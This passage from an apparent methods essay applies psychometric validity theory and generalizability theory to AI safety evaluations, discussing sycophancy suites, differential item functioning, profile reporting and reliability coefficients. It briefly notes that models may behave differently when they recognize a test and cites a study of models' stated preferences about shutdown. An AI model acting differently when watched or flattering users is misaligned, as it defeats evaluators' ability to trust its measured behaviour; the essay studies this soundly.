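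Their 2003 paper limits the causal claim to differences between respondents, because a standard measurement model doesn't explain what happens inside any one of them. It can support the claim that Einstein would outscore a less intelligent person, but not the claim that a quantity called intelligence produced Einstein's answers. Likewise, if one factor accounts for the differences among 100 AI models, it doesn't follow that any of them contains a single tendency that produces its sycophantic replies.

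Researchers can investigate whether behaviors have a common cause more directly with AI models than with people. Borsboom and colleagues contrast intelligence with height, which one can change by giving Einstein platform shoes and seeing whether he reaches a higher shelf. A researcher could fine-tune a copy of a model to be more sycophantic, then check whether its rates of sycophancy rise across all the scenarios by the amounts the fitted curves predict. If they did, that would be good evidence for a common cause, provided the training examples did not resemble the scenarios.

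Other theorists reject the definition. Samuel Messick treated validity as a judgment about how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of the scores. Michael Kane also ties validity to interpretations and uses, and has objected that talk of truth is of little help in many testing situations. In *Rethinking psychological measurement*, Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues agree with Borsboom that validity should remain causal and specific to measurement, and they contrast this view with current professional guidelines.

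Hogan Assessments, a company that sells personality tests, defines validity without traits. It argues that no anatomical structure corresponds to any proposed trait, and that a test is valid if it predicts the outcomes it is meant to predict. Hogan has an interest in not having to show that traits exist, but its definition suits the auditor, since a suite would be valid if its rates predicted how often models misbehave in use.

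But prediction has an invariance problem too. Suppose the models of two families all misbehave in 30% of a suite's scenarios, but in use, family A's models misbehave in 10% of comparable situations and family B's in 20%. The suite might predict use very well within each family but would mislead in comparisons between them, because equal scores would not mean equal risk. To detect this, a researcher would have to compare models from different developers that have the same score, much as in a DIF analysis.

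### Which claims need a trait

The auditor's objection is right about some claims and wrong about others.

| Claim | What it requires | Does it need a trait? |
|---|---|---|
| "A fails more often on this suite" | The same scenarios and format, a judge that is equally accurate for both models, and enough runs | No |
| "A is more sycophantic" | Items that measure the same trait in the same way in both models, or a stated definition of sycophancy as a weighted sum | Only on the reflective reading |
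| "A will fail more often in use" | Scenarios weighted to match use, and the same relation between suite and use for both models | No |

Published rates usually carry the name of a trait, so readers will take "delusional sycophancy: 0.5" as the second claim even when only the first is meant. The HarmBench audit, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, makes a similar distinction. It applies Borsboom's definition and rejects HarmBench as a measure of one attribute, but accepts that a composite score can still rank overall safety, which is enough for some purposes.

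The third claim needs evidence that neither a rate nor an invariance test provides. Researchers learned almost nothing from a well-replicated questionnaire about how models treated users, and a scenario suite could be similarly uninformative if models behave differently when they recognize a test. A common trait would still be useful when nobody knows the mix of situations in use, because the ranking of models would not depend on the mix, provided the new situations are also free of DIF.

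### When the difference between families is the finding

Psychometricians usually treat DIF as a nuisance, but an auditor may find it the most useful result. In the earlier example, one model family gave in more often only in the delusion scenarios. Its developer should know that, and so should anyone who plans to offer those models to vulnerable people.

Gringras found a clear case of models moving in opposite directions. The study compared direct prompting with a map-reduce scaffold, a program that splits a task into parts, sends them to separate model calls and combines the answers. On the same sycophancy questions, the scaffold lowered the share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and raised it by 18.8 points for Llama 4. Across all the models tested on these questions, the average change was about 0.2 points. Someone about to deploy Opus in such a system needs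 to know its own figure, since the average suggests that nothing happens. (The scaffold often dropped the answer options when it split the questions, so the change in format may explain part of the effect.)

The best reply is to accept the point and report the results as a profile. If the family-specific reaction is the finding, a single total is a poor way to present it. A reader learns far more from "A: 40% on S, 15% on T; B: 20% on S, 45% on T" than from "both 30%". Gringras proposes a similar report for safety benchmarks, a matrix of rates with a row for each safety property, a column for each way of deploying the model, and no overall score.

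The rates in a profile can be imprecise, however. If 100 scenarios cover ten types equally, each rate is based on ten scenarios. With a true rate of 30%, the standard error is about 14 points for each rate and about 20 for the difference between two models, so only very large differences would stand out. The researcher should also choose the types before seeing the results, because types picked for their large gaps will tend to show smaller gaps in new data.

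A company choosing one model still has to weigh the entries of a profile against each other, but it can use weights that reflect its own users instead of the generator's mix. A mental health service, for example, could give delusions a higher weight.

### Measuring how far scenarios change the ranking

Generalizability theory lets researchers study rates without assuming a latent trait. The theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, treats each score as one sample from all the measurements a researcher could have taken. The conditions that vary between measurements, such as scenarios, judges or runs, are called facets. Classical test theory divides the variance in scores into true score and error, as *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Scrutinizing the Reliability of a Measure* (2017) explains, while generalizability theory estimates the variance from each source separately.

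If every model faces every scenario several times, the variance in the results has four parts:

σ² = σ²_m + σ²_s + σ²_ms + σ²_e

The term σ²_m is the variance between models' overall rates, and σ²_s is the variance between scenarios in how much misbehavior they bring out. The interaction term σ²_ms measures how much the differences between models change from one scenario to another, and σ²_e is variation between runs. In the earlier example with 60% type S, models A and B have the same overall rate, so all the systematic difference between them is interaction.

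The generalizability coefficient estimates how well the differences between models would hold up in another sample of scenarios:

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_ms/n_s + σ²_e/(n_s n_r))

Here n_s is the number of scenarios and n_r is the number of runs per scenario. A coefficient of 1 means the differences would repeat exactly. In a decision study, a researcher uses the estimated variances to compare designs before collecting more data. Suppose σ²_m is 0.01, σ²_ms is 0.04 and σ²_e is 0.12. The table compares three ways to divide 100 responses per model between scenarios and runs.

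| Scenarios | Runs of each | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.66 |

Adding scenarios helps more than adding runs, because extra runs don't reduce the model-by-scenario interaction term. But the researcher still needs repeated runs to estimate the interaction, because with one response per model and scenario, they can't separate it from chance. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) describes this problem for automated essay scoring.

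The coefficient concerns relative differences between models. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives a second coefficient, Φ, whose error also includes σ²_s/n_s. Φ is appropriate when a developer will release a model only if its rate is below a fixed limit, because a suite that happens to contain mild scenarios makes every model look safer.

A high coefficient applies only to the kind of scenarios sampled. Large enough suites from a generator that writes 70% type S scenarios would almost always rank A above B in misbehavior, while those from a generator that writes 50% would almost always rank B above A. For the coefficient to reflect this difference between generators, the researcher has to use several of them and treat the generator as another facet.

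The interaction resembles DIF but is broader, since it includes the quirks of individual models. A real difference in the trait can also create an interaction in percentages, even when no item has DIF. For example, two models at θ=0.5 and θ=-0.5 differ by 24 points on an item with a=1 and b=0, but by only 5 points if b is 3. The method does not need anchor items, because it defines the gap between families as their average difference over all the scenarios. It therefore counts a shift shared by every scenario as a real difference, which is right for comparing rates but may be wrong for comparing a trait.

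Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied the theory to profiles. Eight models answered questions about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and loss of memory, in five prompt formats. Hung estimated that only 12.4% of the variation between the models' orderings of the outcomes would survive a change of format. The coefficient was 0.348 with five formats. By the same formula, it would be about 0.10 with one format, and reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

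The main analysis covered only five models because three others, including Claude, gave too few scorable answers. It also concerns stated preferences, not misbehavior. Still, containing more detail than a total evidently does not make a profile stable.

Gringras calculated a coefficient of 0.251 for a composite of the four safety benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The interaction between model and benchmark made up about 59% of the variance. The projected coefficient was 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and eight ways of deploying the models. The analysis included only five models, so the data are compatible with both a useless composite and a very reliable one. Gringras concludes that the data don't support using a single safety score for release decisions, and such a wide interval doesn't justify a stronger conclusion.

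The low estimate also depends on treating the four benchmarks as a sample of many possible ones. This is appropriate when the researcher wants to generalize beyond the study's conditions. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats its tasks and raters as samples for this reason. An auditor who cares only about these four benchmarks, equally weighted, would treat them as fixed. The interaction between model and benchmark would then count as part of what the composite measures rather than as error, and the same data would give a much higher coefficient.
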